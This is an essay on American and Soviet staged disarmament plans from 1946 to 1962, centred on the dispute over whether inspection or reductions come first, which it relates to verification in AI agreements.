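# Inspection First or Reductions First: Staged Disarmament Plans from 1946 to 1962 and the Order of Steps in AI Agreements

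## What the quarrel over the order of steps was about

Between 1946 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union put rival disarmament plans before the United Nations. The early plans dealt with atomic weapons. By the end of the period both governments had endorsed general and complete disarmament, under which states would keep only the forces they needed for internal order and would contribute to a UN peace force. None of the plans came into force. One recurring disagreement was over how much inspection should come before, during and after the reductions. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), looking back in *Verification* as Soviet Foreign Ministry officials, described "what should come first - disarmament or control" as a great point at issue. "Control" was the usual word at the time, especially in Soviet documents, for international inspection and supervision of disarmament.

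People working on AI agreements have gone back to nuclear arms control because they expect similar difficulties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists among these difficulties protecting sensitive information and checking a whole country's stock of equipment that has both civil and military uses. The talks of 1946 to 1962 bear on the narrower question of whether states would open their data centres and chips to inspection before agreeing to any limits.

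### Sixteen years of talks

The United States alone had nuclear weapons when the talks began, and it kept a large lead after it lost the monopoly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb, and drops two on Japan in August. |
| January 1946 | The UN General Assembly creates the UN Atomic Energy Commission. |
| June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan for atomic energy. Andrei Gromyko presents a Soviet one five days later. |
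| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission has been idle since July. |
| January 1952 | The General Assembly dissolves that commission and creates the UN Disarmament Commission. |
| October 1952 | Britain tests its first atomic bomb. |
| 1954 to 1957 | The Disarmament Subcommittee meets: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. |
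| May 1955 | Moscow proposes inspection posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields. |
| July 1955 | President Eisenhower proposes Open Skies, a scheme of mutual aerial photography. |
| October 1958 | The three nuclear powers open a separate conference on a test ban. |
| September 1959 | Nikita Khrushchev proposes general and complete disarmament within four years. |
| February 1960 | France tests its first atomic bomb. |
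| March to June 1960 | A Ten-Nation Committee meets until the Soviet Union breaks off the talks. |
| September 1961 | Washington and Moscow publish the McCloy–Zorin principles for future negotiations. |
| March 1962 | The Eighteen-Nation Committee opens in Geneva, and the Soviet Union submits a draft treaty. |
| April 1962 | The United States submits its own outline of a treaty. |
| September 1962 | Gromyko offers to let the two powers keep a few missiles while the rest go. |

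The Soviet delegate in the Subcommittee faced four Western governments. The Ten-Nation Committee had equal numbers from each bloc, and the Eighteen-Nation Committee added eight neutral or non-aligned states, though France and China stayed outside it, as the Acronym Institute's *Conference on Disarmament* notes. The parent Disarmament Commission met only occasionally after 1959, according to *United Nations Disarmament Commission*, a short history from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The test-ban conference ended in January 1962, and its three members continued as a subcommittee of the Eighteen-Nation Committee.

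### Why states disarm in stages

Two states that distrust each other will not scrap all their arms at once, because if one cheated, the other would be defenceless against it. A staged plan divides disarmament into stages, and the parties must complete each one before starting the next. If one of them cheats or withdraws during the first stage, the other has given up only part of its forces.

Stages also give the inspectors time. Baruch said in 1946 that an international atomic authority would "require time to become fully organized and effective" (quoted in *The politics of verification*, a study by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute). Some tasks may need much longer. In *Arms inspection* (1962), Lawrence Finkelstein of the Carnegie Endowment thought that no inspection system of the time could establish that a country had no hidden stock of nuclear weapons. He therefore wanted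 measures that carried such a high risk left to the late stages, after several smaller agreements had succeeded.

Any stage of a disarmament plan may turn out to be the last, so each has to be safe to stop at. Washington and Moscow accepted this in the McCloy–Zorin principles, which their UN delegates circulated as the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961). Under these principles, no state should gain a military advantage at any stage. This was hard to arrange because the United States expected to start with the lead in nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union with the lead in conventional ones, so the same cut would weaken them in different ways.

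Inspection makes this harder still, because it can harm a state even when nobody disarms. Inspectors who have visited a missile base know where it is. If the talks collapse a week later, the state that let them in has revealed a target and got nothing in return. Exposure is the harm a state suffers when inspection reveals its secrets or targets, whether or not the promised limits follow. SIPRI found the methods of arms-control monitoring indistinguishable from those of military intelligence, since one government agency can use a photograph to confirm compliance and another can use the same photograph to aim a missile.

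A reduction without inspection has the opposite defect, because a government may fake it. It can burn old aircraft for the newsreels and keep the good ones, or replace at one factory what it scraps at another. The state that believed the promise has then disarmed alone and may need years of development and production to catch up.

The order a government asks for depends largely on which of these dangers it fears more. The American position, which may be called verification-first, was that inspection must be working, and must cover what a state keeps, before or during large reductions. The Americans considered a promise to disarm worthless until somebody could check it. The Soviet position, limits-first, was that bans or reductions must be binding before a state opens itself to wide inspection. Khrushchev explained why in July 1961 to John McCloy, President Kennedy's adviser on disarmament.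 If monitoring came first and disarmament later, he said, "such monitoring would be nothing other than intelligence" (record kept by Usachev and Sukhodrev, 1961, *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*).

Each government offered what the other wanted, but only at a later stage. Khrushchev told McCloy in the same conversation that inspectors could go anywhere once there were no weapons and no armies, because there would be nothing left to spy on. Baruch had offered to hand over American atomic activities step by step as international control came into effect.

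It is hard to say how sincere all this was. SIPRI reports that one historian used the term "onus-shifting" for the habit of making proposals that governments knew the other side would reject. Finkelstein suspected that governments sometimes preferred to argue about inspection because bargaining over weapons would have shown what they really feared. He also cites the British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker, who held that in 1952, and again from 1954 to 1957, the delegates disagreed about the size and kind of reductions rather than about inspection. The speeches therefore probably exaggerate how much of an obstacle the order of steps was. Still, the dispute was not a sham, since SIPRI, after allowing for the posturing, finds an honest difference over how intrusive inspection should be.

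### Three questions behind two slogans

By 1962 each side had a slogan, which Finkelstein gives as "no more control than there is disarmament" for Moscow and "no more disarmament than there is control" for Washington. Read literally, the slogans are compatible, since together they require control and disarmament to advance together, and both governments said at various times that they would accept that. The conflict comes from the word "control", which covers at least three separate matters: when inspection starts, what the inspectors may look at, and who decides that a stage is complete.

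The two sides began far apart on timing and moved closer. Gromyko's 1946 proposal put a convention banning atomic weapons first and left the methods of enforcing it for later. By 1961 Khrushchev was telling McCloy that "each stage should have its own monitoring", and the joint principles of that September called for control from beginning to end. If the quarrel had been only about when control should start, one would have expected a treaty soon after.

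The delegates also disputed what to discuss first. Soviet negotiators wanted agreement on the goal before any discussion of inspection machinery. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet ambassador at the test-ban talks, compared the Western approach to quarreling over how to preserve a bearskin, and which brand of mothballs to buy, while the bear was still alive in the woods. SIPRI suggests an American might have replied that if nobody knows how to preserve the skin, shooting the bear may be a waste of time. Both arguments have some merit. Two parties that have already agreed on a valuable goal have a reason to settle the details of inspection, but an agreed goal is worth little if no inspection could ever make it believable.

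The two sides found it harder to agree on what inspectors could look at. Everyone accepted that inspectors should watch the destruction of weapons, but they disagreed about whether inspectors should also check retained armaments, the weapons and forces a state is allowed to keep after a reduction. McCloy insisted on checking that "retained armed forces and armaments do not exceed agreed levels at any stage". His Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, replied that his government favoured the strictest control over disarmament but was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments".

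An example shows why the distinction mattered. Suppose a treaty requires each side to cut its missiles by 30 per cent, and one state declares that it has 100. Inspectors watch 30 missiles being destroyed at the agreed site. If the declaration was true, 70 remain and the state has kept its word. If the state had 200, 170 remain and it has cut only 15 per cent, half of what it promised. The inspectors would see the same thing in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, they would have to count the missiles at the start or those left over, which means going where the missiles are.

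Finkelstein pointed out that what inspectors need to see depends on how the obligation is worded. Had the treaty said only "destroy 30 missiles", they would have needed only to watch the destruction. To check a percentage cut, they also need to know the total, and to check a ceiling of 70, they need to know how many missiles remain. A production ban similarly requires someone to make sure that a closed factory has not reopened elsewhere. Finkelstein found it hard to see how anyone could reasonably dispute this, and the logic does look sound. But the inspected country is still exposed, because inspectors who can certify that 70 missiles remain may well have learned where all 70 are, and a government that expects the agreement to fail will think about that first.

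The two powers did not resolve the point in 1961. They reached their joint statement by leaving out the sentence about retained armaments. The American negotiators McCloy and Dean recommended the omission in *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, on the understanding that Washington would keep making the demand it contained.

Whoever has the power to declare a stage finished can hold up the whole programme. In March 1955 the Western members of the Subcommittee proposed that no stage should begin until the inspection body had reported that it could enforce that stage effectively. To the American government this looked like ordinary prudence. Kokeyev and Androsov concede that the West insisted on verification partly out of a genuine wish for agreements that would work, but they add that it often used the subject as a pretext for dragging out talks in which it did not want progress.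 Such a rule would have given a reluctant government plenty of opportunity to do so, since inspectors are never quite ready in every respect.

Under the opposite arrangement, where the decision goes to a body in which each great power has a veto, a state that has cheated can block the finding against it, and a state that has changed its mind can stop the programme without giving a reason. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union wanted the inspectors only to report, and wanted any punishment left to the UN Security Council, where it had a veto.

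The joint principles of 1961 set two conditions for moving to a new stage. The parties must have carried out and verified the measures of the previous stage, and any additional inspection needed for the next stage must be ready to operate. The text calls for "a decision" that both conditions are met but does not specify who makes it.

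## The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply, 1946 to 1948

American officials were planning in stages before negotiations began. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed the government's wartime research, proposed that countries first share basic science and then open their materials and plants to UN inspectors. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the final stage. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, count this as the first proposal to emphasise stages. In December the State Department loosened the sequence so that a new stage could begin before the previous one was complete. When Secretary of State James Byrnes then left key passages on stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow, President Truman was upset and Byrnes had to put them back. A month later the UN General Assembly told its new Atomic Energy Commission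 to work by separate stages too.

### The order in the Acheson–Lilienthal report

Byrnes asked Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson to chair a committee on atomic policy. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, March 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. The central idea came largely from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

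The consultants had little faith in inspection by itself. Inspectors at a nationally owned plant have to work out what its managers intend. If the authority alone may run such plants, any other plant the inspectors find is a violation, whatever its owners claim it is for.

Acheson's committee included John McCloy, who later negotiated the 1961 principles. The committee forwarded the report with a covering letter that named four points at which the United States would have to release information.

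| When | What the United States would release |
|---|---|
| While the UN and national legislatures discuss the plan | Enough for them to judge whether it could work |
| When governments set up the authority | Most of the remaining scientific knowledge |
| When the authority is ready to run industrial plants | The technical know-how for production |
| When the authority is ready to take over research on explosives | How to build the bomb |

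The committee estimated that even the first release of information might save a well-equipped country as much as a year of a five-year bomb programme, though it doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could move that fast. The consultants accepted this risk because the other delegations had to know enough to see that the Americans were not withholding anything important.

The authority would take over physical things in a similar order, starting with raw materials, then industrial production, then explosives. In their chapter on the transition, reprinted as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants fixed only the first step. The authority had to begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium and gaining control of them, because nothing else would work without that. They left the timetable for the rest to negotiation, including the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the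 Los Alamos laboratory and the bombs. They wrote that the timing might decide whether governments accepted the scheme but would not affect whether it worked.

The technical advice therefore left Washington considerable room to bargain over when it would give up its bombs. Acheson's committee also left the timing open. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some point, but the committee declined to recommend when.

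The consultants also had to reassure Americans. They pointed out that if the effort collapsed halfway, the plants and stockpiles would still be on American soil and the United States would still be ahead. Soviet readers could see that same advantage as a good reason to stay out of the plan.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American case at the UN. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He gave private industry a larger part in mining and refining, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, but kept the authority and its control of dangerous plants. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official history, treats enforcement as his one major change. The consultants had avoided the subject because they did not want to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union.

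In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June, Baruch (1946) proposed that governments first agree on an adequate system of control, including renunciation of the bomb. They would then put the system into effective operation and set punishments for violations. After that, bomb production would stop, existing bombs would be disposed of under the treaty's terms, and the authority would receive full information on how to produce atomic energy.

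Baruch committed his government further than Acheson's committee had in one respect, because he tied the end of bomb production to a definite event, the point at which a system of control took effect. But he offered no date and no test for whether the system was "adequate" or "effective", and people can argue about that for a long time.

Meanwhile, the survey of uranium and thorium would be among the authority's first tasks. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, thought this unfair. He argued that the Soviet Union had two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its ores, and that Washington was "asking her to reveal her only two cards immediately". The Americans could learn about both and then decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could leave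 without losing much.

The asymmetry predated Baruch, although they list it among the features of his plan. The consultants had already put the raw-materials survey first and expected American plants to stay where they were for years. Baruch kept this order and added penalties.

The survey would have told the Americans a lot about Soviet uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and could not quickly exploit poor ore, and much of Washington's confidence in a long monopoly rested on that belief. The Americans were themselves secretly trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, but they had less to lose from disclosure than the Soviet Union did because they already had bombs.

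### The quarrel over the veto

Baruch argued that violations had to be punished quickly. Once the authority had built plants in several countries, a government might seize the plant on its territory and have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Yet under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block any penalty. Baruch wanted them to give up that right in atomic cases only, so that there would be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

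Moscow had made the veto a condition of joining the UN. In December 1945 Soviet diplomats accepted the new atomic commission provided that, on security matters, it answered to the Security Council, where they could veto any decision.

Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought Baruch was wrong to make an issue of the veto in the UN Security Council. Wallace said that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act, even by going to war, and a veto would not stop them. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that removing the veto had no strategic value, and suggest that Baruch had promoted the idea so heavily to the American public that he could no longer drop it.

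The critics seem right about punishment. A veto could still block a finding that anyone had cheated, but negotiators might have found a narrower remedy for that narrower problem. Baruch instead spent much of the summer on the clause Moscow was least likely to accept, and less on the timetable, where the consultants had seen room to negotiate.

### Gromyko's convention

Andrei Gromyko answered on 19 June with a draft convention. He later read its terms to the UN Security Council, as recorded in *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Governments would promise never to use atomic weapons and to ban their production and storage. They would destroy all stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months after the convention took effect. They would pass laws with severe penalties for violators within six months.

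Gromyko's proposal made some provision for control. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable sent that evening, describes two committees that he wanted the commission to set up. One would arrange the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods. The other would draft agreements such as his convention and study how to police production and impose sanctions. He set no deadline for the policing, although the convention had one. According to the Department of Energy history, he wanted measures to ensure compliance considered only after the convention was in operation.

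In his 1986 memoir *A forerunner of the NPT?*, Goldschmidt, the scientific adviser to the French delegation, calls this unilateral American disarmament with no international check. That fairly describes the first three months, because only the United States had bombs to destroy and nobody would have been watching the other countries.

The United States had very few bombs. Official counts declassified by the US Department of Energy (1993) show 9 weapons in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Goldschmidt remembered about half a dozen in mid-1946, a little below the official count, and two dozen in mid-1948, about half the official count. However, the stockpile grew so fast between the 1947 and 1948 counts that the exact month matters. The NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* gives higher, unofficial estimates of 11 for 1946 and 110 for 1948.

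Goldschmidt argues that the United States had too few bombs to hide a significant number, so an inspector could have checked an American declaration more easily then than at any time since. But two or three hidden bombs, which hardly matter when each side has thousands, might matter a great deal when everyone else has none. Baruch told the commission only that presumably no nation would start a war with a single bomb.

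The small size of the American stockpile was also secret, and Zaidi and Dafoe list its disclosure among the risks of negotiating for the United States. A rival who learned in 1946 that the United States had nine weapons might have found its arsenal less frightening.

Over the summer Gromyko defended his draft against delegates who wanted more than a pledge. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from July 1946, describes him insisting that each state should punish violators inside its own borders. It also describes the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, listing weapons bans that had failed, beginning with the ban on poisoning wells. In August, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated and said that only co-operation among nations could guarantee control. He later added that anyone could raise the fear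 of cheating against any treaty, yet countries still sign them. That is true, but the first country to break a ban on atomic bombs would have a monopoly of them, a danger that most treaties do not carry.

### Stalin, Molotov and the vote of December 1946

On 12 October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a member of the Soviet delegation, wrote to Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov and Lavrentii Beria that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification of any kind. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, uses Stalin's papers to trace what followed. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan in the General Assembly and proposed a general reduction in arms, with a ban on atomic weapons as its main task, but still did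 not mention inspection.

The Americans criticised the omission. On 7 November Molotov cabled Stalin to suggest adding a point on permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, set up within the Security Council system. Stalin approved it two days later, commenting only that inspection of atomic energy should be separate from inspection of other arms cuts, because the first would be permanent and the second temporary.

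Holloway warns against reading too much into this. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and he also wanted to deny the United States any political advantage from its monopoly, so he needed a coherent alternative to the Baruch Plan, whether or not he expected anyone to accept it. The cables support this interpretation, since Molotov proposed inspection in reply to criticism. They contain no discussion of which Soviet plants foreigners might enter.

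A private conversation in October had suggested the same thing. Arkady Sobolev, a Soviet diplomat, told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that his country was not interested in the Baruch proposals and wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. Lindsay concluded that even if the United States stopped making bombs, the Russians would not accept inspection in return. One conversation is weak evidence, but if Lindsay was right, a limits-first agreement would have failed as well.

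Baruch now pressed for a vote. Gromyko (1946) sent Baruch's draft findings of 5 December to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*. The findings put the ban on atomic weapons in the same treaty that would create the control system. Baruch argued that a ban alone could not protect countries that obeyed it. Under the findings, the commission, where the Soviet Union could count on one vote besides its own, would supervise the transition and decide when each stage was complete.

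On 30 December the commission adopted its report by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The delegates did not know that the first Soviet reactor had started up on 25 December. The majority could not act on the report because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Baruch resigned soon afterwards, and Frederic Osborn, a corporation executive, replaced him.

### Soviet inspection, with conditions

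In 1947 the Soviet delegates began to offer inspection in some detail, and at one point they wanted it sooner than the Americans did. By Gromyko's account in the UN Security Council record, he wanted inspectors in every plant that made nuclear fuel as soon as a convention came into force. Other delegations asked that the control agency exist first and that inspection cover mines at the same time, and he accepted both amendments. He complained that the Americans had a detailed programme for inspecting mines but would not name a date for inspecting the plants.

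Gromyko's speech was one-sided, but his complaint had some merit. Only the United States had industrial-scale atomic plants. Starting with the mines would reveal what the Americans most wanted to know about the Soviet Union, while starting with the plants would reveal what the Soviets most wanted to know about the United States. The two governments were therefore arguing about whose secrets would come out first, as well as about inspection and disarmament.

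The full Soviet scheme, which Goldschmidt reprints, followed on 11 June 1947. An International Control Commission, within the framework of the Security Council, would have its own inspectors. They would visit mines and plants periodically, check the accounts, weigh and analyse materials, and examine stocks. They could open a special investigation if they suspected a violation. The commission could make recommendations to governments and the Security Council, but it could not punish anyone. Governments would keep their own plants. The Soviets ruled out continuous inspection, arguing that it would turn into management.

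The offer differed greatly from the position of the previous summer. The next day, Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris that the chance of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. He described the offer as a trade in which the Americans would lift their curtain of nuclear secrecy and the Soviet Union would lift the Iron Curtain far enough for regular visits.

Moscow's condition was that the convention banning the weapons be in force, not just signed, before governments concluded the second convention, which would create the inspectors. As in 1946, the bombs would have to be eliminated first, and the Americans were never going to accept that.

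The commission held very few meetings on the Soviet scheme. The majority was working out its own plan, and spent many sessions on whether the international agency should own uranium ore still in the ground. On 5 April 1948 the commission rejected the Soviet proposals by 9 votes to 2, endorsing a statement that Goldschmidt had helped to write with experts from Britain, Canada and China. The majority objected that periodic visits would not stop a government from diverting material, that inspectors would have no effective way to find hidden plants, and that nothing provided for prompt enforcement. Moscow also would not set up even "such a feeble scheme of control" until all atomic weapons were gone.

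The point about hidden plants was the strongest. Inspectors could investigate a suspicion, but if they regularly visited only known sites, they would have few reasons to suspect an unknown one. The majority's agency would have had broad rights to search for undeclared mines and factories anywhere in the world. Moscow feared these rights most, because inspectors looking for a secret factory would also see much else.

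According to a parliamentary paper from the National Library of New Zealand, Soviet speakers replied that the Americans had praised inspection as the best method of control and then lost interest once Moscow offered it. This is unfair at least to the consultants, who had rejected inspection without international ownership in March 1946, before Moscow made any offer.

### The offer of simultaneous conventions

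The commission reported in May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, that it had reached an impasse. A month later, Gromyko was still arguing in the Security Council that control made sense only after a decision to ban the weapons, because one has to know what one is controlling and why.

That autumn, when the General Assembly met in Paris, the Soviet Union changed its position on the order of steps. It proposed two conventions, one banning atomic weapons and one on control, which governments would sign together and bring into force together. In the UN General Assembly's *Hundred and Fifty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1948), the Yugoslav delegate, Ristić, defended the draft as logical, simple and coherent.

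This appeared to give up the condition that had done most to defeat the proposals of 1947. It also came close to what the other side was asking for. According to a United Nations record of the Assembly's First Committee that year, one speaker rejected prohibition first and control afterwards, and insisted that both begin together. The speaker immediately added that the Soviet control plan did not offer adequate security.

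That was the main reason the majority refused. Moscow had changed its position on when control would start but not on what it would involve, and the April objections still applied to periodic inspection of nationally owned plants under a Security Council with a veto. A Soviet directive of November 1948, which Holloway lists, suggests that Moscow would not soon change its position further. The majority wanted the agency to set each country's quota of atomic production, and the directive instructed Soviet delegates to call quotas useless without a ban.

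"Simultaneous" was also ambiguous, because two conventions can enter into force on the same day even if one takes far longer to carry out. Destroying 50 bombs takes weeks or months, while recruiting inspectors and sending them to every mine and plant might take years. If the three-month deadline of 1946 still applied, the United States could have finished disarming before inspection had properly begun. Ristić weakened his case by telling the Assembly, in the same speech, that the first step must be to destroy the existing weapons, and that nobody could trust an international agency until that was done.

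On 4 November the Assembly endorsed the majority's plan and asked the permanent members of the commission to consult one another. It did not ask Moscow to tie the destruction of the bombs to the arrival of the inspectors, as a delegate who wanted agreement might have done. According to a resolution in the United Nations (1949) record, the commission was still dealing with the Soviet offer on 29 July 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

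The test reduced the inequality that had made it so hard to agree on the order of steps. In a later United Nations debate, the American delegate, Hickerson, could promise that nuclear fuel would be removed from American and Soviet weapons at the same moment. He still insisted that an international agency run the dangerous plants, because otherwise nobody could be sure that governments were not secretly diverting material.

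### Whether anyone meant it

Some historians see the American plan as a sincere attempt to give up the bomb, and others think Baruch designed it to be refused. They disagree partly about whose plan it was. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the historians Barton Bernstein and Gregg Herken, find every sign that the consultants who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report believed in it. The report may have needed more critical scrutiny. Bernstein found that American scientists put far more energy that year into winning civilian control of atomic energy at home than into studying the plans for international control.

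Baruch's motives are harder to judge. The historian Shane Maddock sees his version of the plan as a propaganda ploy from the start. Zaidi and Dafoe mention this explanation but also suggest vanity, a wish to protect private industry and a wish to limit the damage if Moscow cheated. They judge that Baruch and his team wanted control only on terms that required no substantial compromise from the United States, and that by the middle of 1946 the administration as a whole was negotiating for show. None of this proves that Baruch wanted a refusal, and he would quite possibly have been delighted if Moscow had accepted. But he was not prepared to concede anything to get its agreement, and Moscow had little reason to allow a survey of its uranium with nothing in return.

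The evidence of insincerity is stronger on the Soviet side, at least for 1946. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that Moscow did not expect anyone to accept Gromyko's convention and hoped, among other things, to learn about the American programme. In a remark quoted by Holloway, Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". The Soviet reactor that started up on Christmas Eve is stronger evidence than Gromyko's recollection, which is weak on its own, or the published cables, which are mostly about tactics at the UN.

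Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure of the talks was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They argue that better drafting or a more tactful American negotiator would not have changed the outcome, and that success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or two powers of equal strength. They are probably right about 1946, because Stalin wanted a bomb, the Americans wanted to keep theirs until they felt safe, and no order of steps could have satisfied both.

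The later offers leave a little more room for doubt. Goldschmidt, who had helped to defeat the first of them, later wondered whether the majority had missed a unique chance. He thought serious talks on inspection might have led, after the first Soviet test, to an agreement that left two countries with a few bombs each, although he did not think either power would have renounced the bomb in 1948. He also allowed that the Politburo may have offered inspection in 1947 only because its condition about the ban made a refusal certain. Moscow dropped that condition in 1948, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but by then Soviet diplomats knew the majority had other reasons to refuse.

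## The Soviet plan of May 1955, Open Skies and Khrushchev's programme of 1959

In September 1954, eighteen months after Stalin's death, the Soviet Union dropped its demand that nuclear weapons be banned regardless of conventional cuts or inspection, and agreed to negotiate on the basis of an Anglo-French plan that linked nuclear disarmament to conventional disarmament. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) describes some wavering afterwards. In February 1955 Moscow again asked for the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks, but in March it returned to the Anglo-French plan.

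By then both sides wanted to freeze conventional forces, then cut them in two stages. The Western governments proposed ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. The Soviet Union wanted all five to cut their forces by a third, which would have preserved its lead in manpower. It also wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons at the beginning of the second stage, while the West wanted to do so at the end. In April Britain and France proposed a compromise in which elimination would start once states had made 75 per cent of the conventional cuts. The United States and Canada withheld their approval until they had seen the Soviet response.

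### The proposal of 10 May 1955

In its response, the Soviet Union accepted the Western ceilings, the Western timing for nuclear weapons and a single control body in place of two successive ones. It also proposed to stop nuclear tests in the first stage, which no great power had suggested before. Each stage would last a year. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said the plan looked "too good to be true", and his American colleague, James Wadsworth, was gratified that Moscow had largely accepted Western ideas.

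The differences that remained were mostly about inspection.

| Question | Western position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| When must inspectors be in place? | Before a stage begins | At the moment it begins |
| When does the next stage start? | When the control body reports that it is ready, with only tentative deadlines | On a fixed schedule |
| What may inspectors visit? | Whatever they need to see to do their job | Places that the agreement lists as subject to control |

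The two sides differed little on the first question. The second, who could hold up the programme, was an old dispute, and Soviet writers called the Western rule a leftover from the Baruch Plan. The third mattered most because inspectors confined to a list of sites would miss secret factories, an objection the Western majority had raised in 1948.

Moscow unexpectedly conceded that a government could make atomic and hydrogen bombs in secret factories that inspectors would not find, and warned that a treaty promising otherwise would create a false sense of security. Premier Nikolai Bulganin said the next day, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." The West had been saying for years that governments could hide nuclear stocks. Now that Moscow agreed, it could no longer ask for a simple ban without inspection, but it had a new reason to refuse wide inspection, which would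 expose Soviet factories and still not find the bombs.

Clemens and Griffiths point out the contradiction in proposing complete nuclear disarmament while admitting that nobody could verify it. Moscow proposed to build confidence first. It wanted the powers to settle their main political disputes, and it proposed control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields during the first stage. An army about to invade has to move men and equipment through such places, so the inspectors there would watch for preparations for a surprise attack rather than look for bombs. Once governments trusted one another more, they might allow unrestricted inspection or decide that they no longer needed it. Clemens and Griffiths think Moscow more likely had the second outcome in mind.

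The posts would have put foreigners at Soviet railway junctions while most of the weapons still existed, which suggests that the Soviet Union did not refuse all inspection until others had disarmed. But the locations were fixed in advance, and the inspectors would have learned much more about traffic than about arms factories.

The proposal had other weaknesses from the Western point of view. All foreign bases would have to close in 1956 and 1957, many details would wait for a world conference, and the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, would deal with violations.

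### Why Washington withdrew its own plan

The Western governments invited the Soviet leaders to a summit on the day Moscow made its proposal. They then adjourned the Subcommittee on 18 May, although the Soviet delegates wanted to continue and have an agreement ready for the summit. At the Geneva summit in July, Bulganin presented a revised version of the Soviet plan, without the two-year timetable or the passage on hidden weapons. He added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 men for smaller powers, which would have prevented West Germany from raising the army of 500,000 that NATO planned. The Western leaders did not mention the plan that their delegates had defended that spring.

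On 6 September Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant on disarmament, placed a "reservation" on every position the United States had taken before the summit. By December a delegate at the United Nations (1955) was saying that other proposals had superseded the general acceptance of force ceilings and the considerable agreement on stages.

The Western delegates said that they needed more research into the difficulties of control that Moscow had described. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, recounts that Eisenhower told the Soviet defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, in July that no inspector could find 500 atomic bombs if the United States wished to hide them. That was a good reason to hesitate over a treaty eliminating nuclear weapons. But the Western governments had known about the problem when they proposed such a treaty in March, and oddly, it became decisive only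 after Moscow agreed with them about it. The difficulty of finding hidden bombs also does not explain why Washington withdrew the troop ceilings, since soldiers are much harder to hide.

Evangelista (1990) offers a simpler explanation in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*. He thinks the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms by May 1955, and concludes from declassified American documents that the United States did not want an agreement at the time.

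He puts this in terms of game theory. A government faces four possible outcomes: it arms while its rival disarms, both disarm, both arm, or it disarms while its rival arms. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, each government ranks the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. Both would be better off disarming together than arming together, but each is tempted to cheat and afraid that the other will. Good inspection can help because it makes cheating harder. In Deadlock, a government would rather have both sides arm than both disarm. Inspection cannot produce a treaty in that case, because the government does not want the treaty even if everyone obeys it.

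Evangelista uses the case to test two theories of how rivals come to cooperate. Under Tit-for-Tat, each side copies the other's last move. Under GRIT, one side makes a series of small concessions to reduce tension and invites the other to respond. Under either theory, the Soviet concessions of May should have brought American ones, but Washington withdrew its offer. Evangelista argues that Tit-for-Tat treats a government as a single person and overlooks domestic pressure to arm, while GRIT puts too much weight on the mistrust of individual leaders. He thinks one has to look at the coalitions inside each government.

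McDonnell's account of American policy fits this reading fairly well. Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union at a cost the American economy could bear, and he worried that disarmament talks would reduce the American lead. In February 1955 he told his National Security Council that the subject reminded him of Carthage, which trusted Roman promises, gave up its arms and was then attacked. He appointed Stassen the next month, after agreeing that American disarmament policy needed a review. The American delegates therefore spent the spring defending a plan that their government was reconsidering.

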